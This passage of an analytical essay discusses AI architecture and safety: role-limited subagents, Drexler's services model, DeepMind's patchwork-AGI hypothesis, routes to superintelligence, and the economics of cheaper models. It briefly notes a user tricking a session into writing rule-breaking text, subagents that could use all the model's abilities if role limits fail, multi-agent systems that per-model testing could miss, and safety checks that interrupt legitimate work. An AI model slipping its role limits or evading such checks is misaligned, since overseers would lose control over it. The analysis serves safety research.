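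For restricting access, it is better to count systems by role. An agent that reviews files doesn't need the company's passwords or the ability to send email, and engineers can enforce both restrictions without understanding the network. The same commenter had noticed that a fresh GPT-4 session could spot rule-breaking text that a user had tricked another session into writing. Giving the fresh session a different role provided some protection, even though both sessions used the same weights.

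Drexler, however, wanted the components themselves to lack abilities outside their task. He expected a vision system, for example, to be unable to prove theorems. But a file-reviewing subagent in Codex may run on a model that can also plan a chemical synthesis or break into a computer. The subagent's role limits what it sees and does, but not what it knows. If those limits fail, it can use all of the model's abilities.

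### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind extend Drexler's idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. They think AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this patchwork AGI and credit Drexler's services model as a precedent.

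Their example is a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the documents, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. Together they produce a report that none of them could have produced alone. Kim and colleagues also found that teams outperformed single agents most clearly on financial analysis.

The example doesn't explain why each agent would fail alone. The agent that runs code may be unable to find the filings only because nobody gave it a search tool. If so, one agent with all the tools would have the same ability as the team. Tomašev and colleagues accept that much of the specialisation may come from tools and scaffolds, and that the agents may be copies of one base model. The agents in such a patchwork would have different permissions but get their competence from a single network, which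 is roughly how Codex works.

A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise because no single system would pass a test on a particular day. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Ordinary safety testing could miss such a system because developers mostly test one model at a time.

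The premise that individual models fall well short of general ability has weakened since 2025. Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but by late 2026 agents often finished ones that take a day or more. Yet *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, still describes a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for human-level AGI. It lists the ability to keep learning after training among the missing pieces.

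Genewein and colleagues focus on what comes after AGI and describe four routes to artificial superintelligence, which they characterise as AI more capable than large organisations of people. One is to keep scaling up models, data and computing power. Another is for many AGI agents to coordinate, perhaps as an automated company or through a market. The other two are new technical approaches and AI that improves AI research. They expect progress on several routes at once, with gains on one helping the others. For example, a better model makes a better team member, and a team of agents can produce training data for the next model.

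Genewein and colleagues treat scaling and coordination separately because they improve different things. Running a million copies of a model does not make any copy more intelligent, though it may be enough to staff a very large organisation. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from the variety of their members. Identical copies can do a great deal of work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question how much they can gain from the variety that different prompts and memories provide. Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Barnett about the copies is over this question.

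### Cost, liability and demand

The case for a patchwork is largely economic. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so customers will choose cheaper models that are good enough.

In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a quarter of those prices for GPT-6.2 Sol (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). On one programming test, Sol scored within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Keverenge (*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026) explains that cost matters more now that ChatGPT Work takes on whole projects instead of single questions.

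Sending easy jobs to Sol saves money, so customers would have reason to split work between the models even if Astra were better at everything. The split is therefore weak evidence that skills are separate by nature. Cheaper computing may not end it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed job falls at least fourfold a year, so Astra's work could cost as much next year as Sol's does now. But the small models will get cheaper too, and customers will find harder jobs for the large ones.

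Safety and liability also give companies reasons to divide a system into separate models and checks, even when this doesn't improve its answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI likewise accepts that its checks on Astra sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A company facing lawsuits or regulators has reason to keep a separate checker even if it is rarely needed.

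Customers can also push the other way, towards general products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for businesses promotes the model as a way to avoid redesigning workflows and building custom integrations. A buyer who wants one contract and one system to learn will favour a general product, whether or not a single network is the best way to build it.

These pressures would shape products under almost any training method, so the design of Codex doesn't show whether end-to-end RL leads to single, opaque systems. Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year, the stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more, often on artificial RL tasks. RL may therefore have shaped the newest products more than it shaped the models in most published before-and-after experiments, but OpenAI's announcements can't confirm this because they list scores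 only for the finished models.
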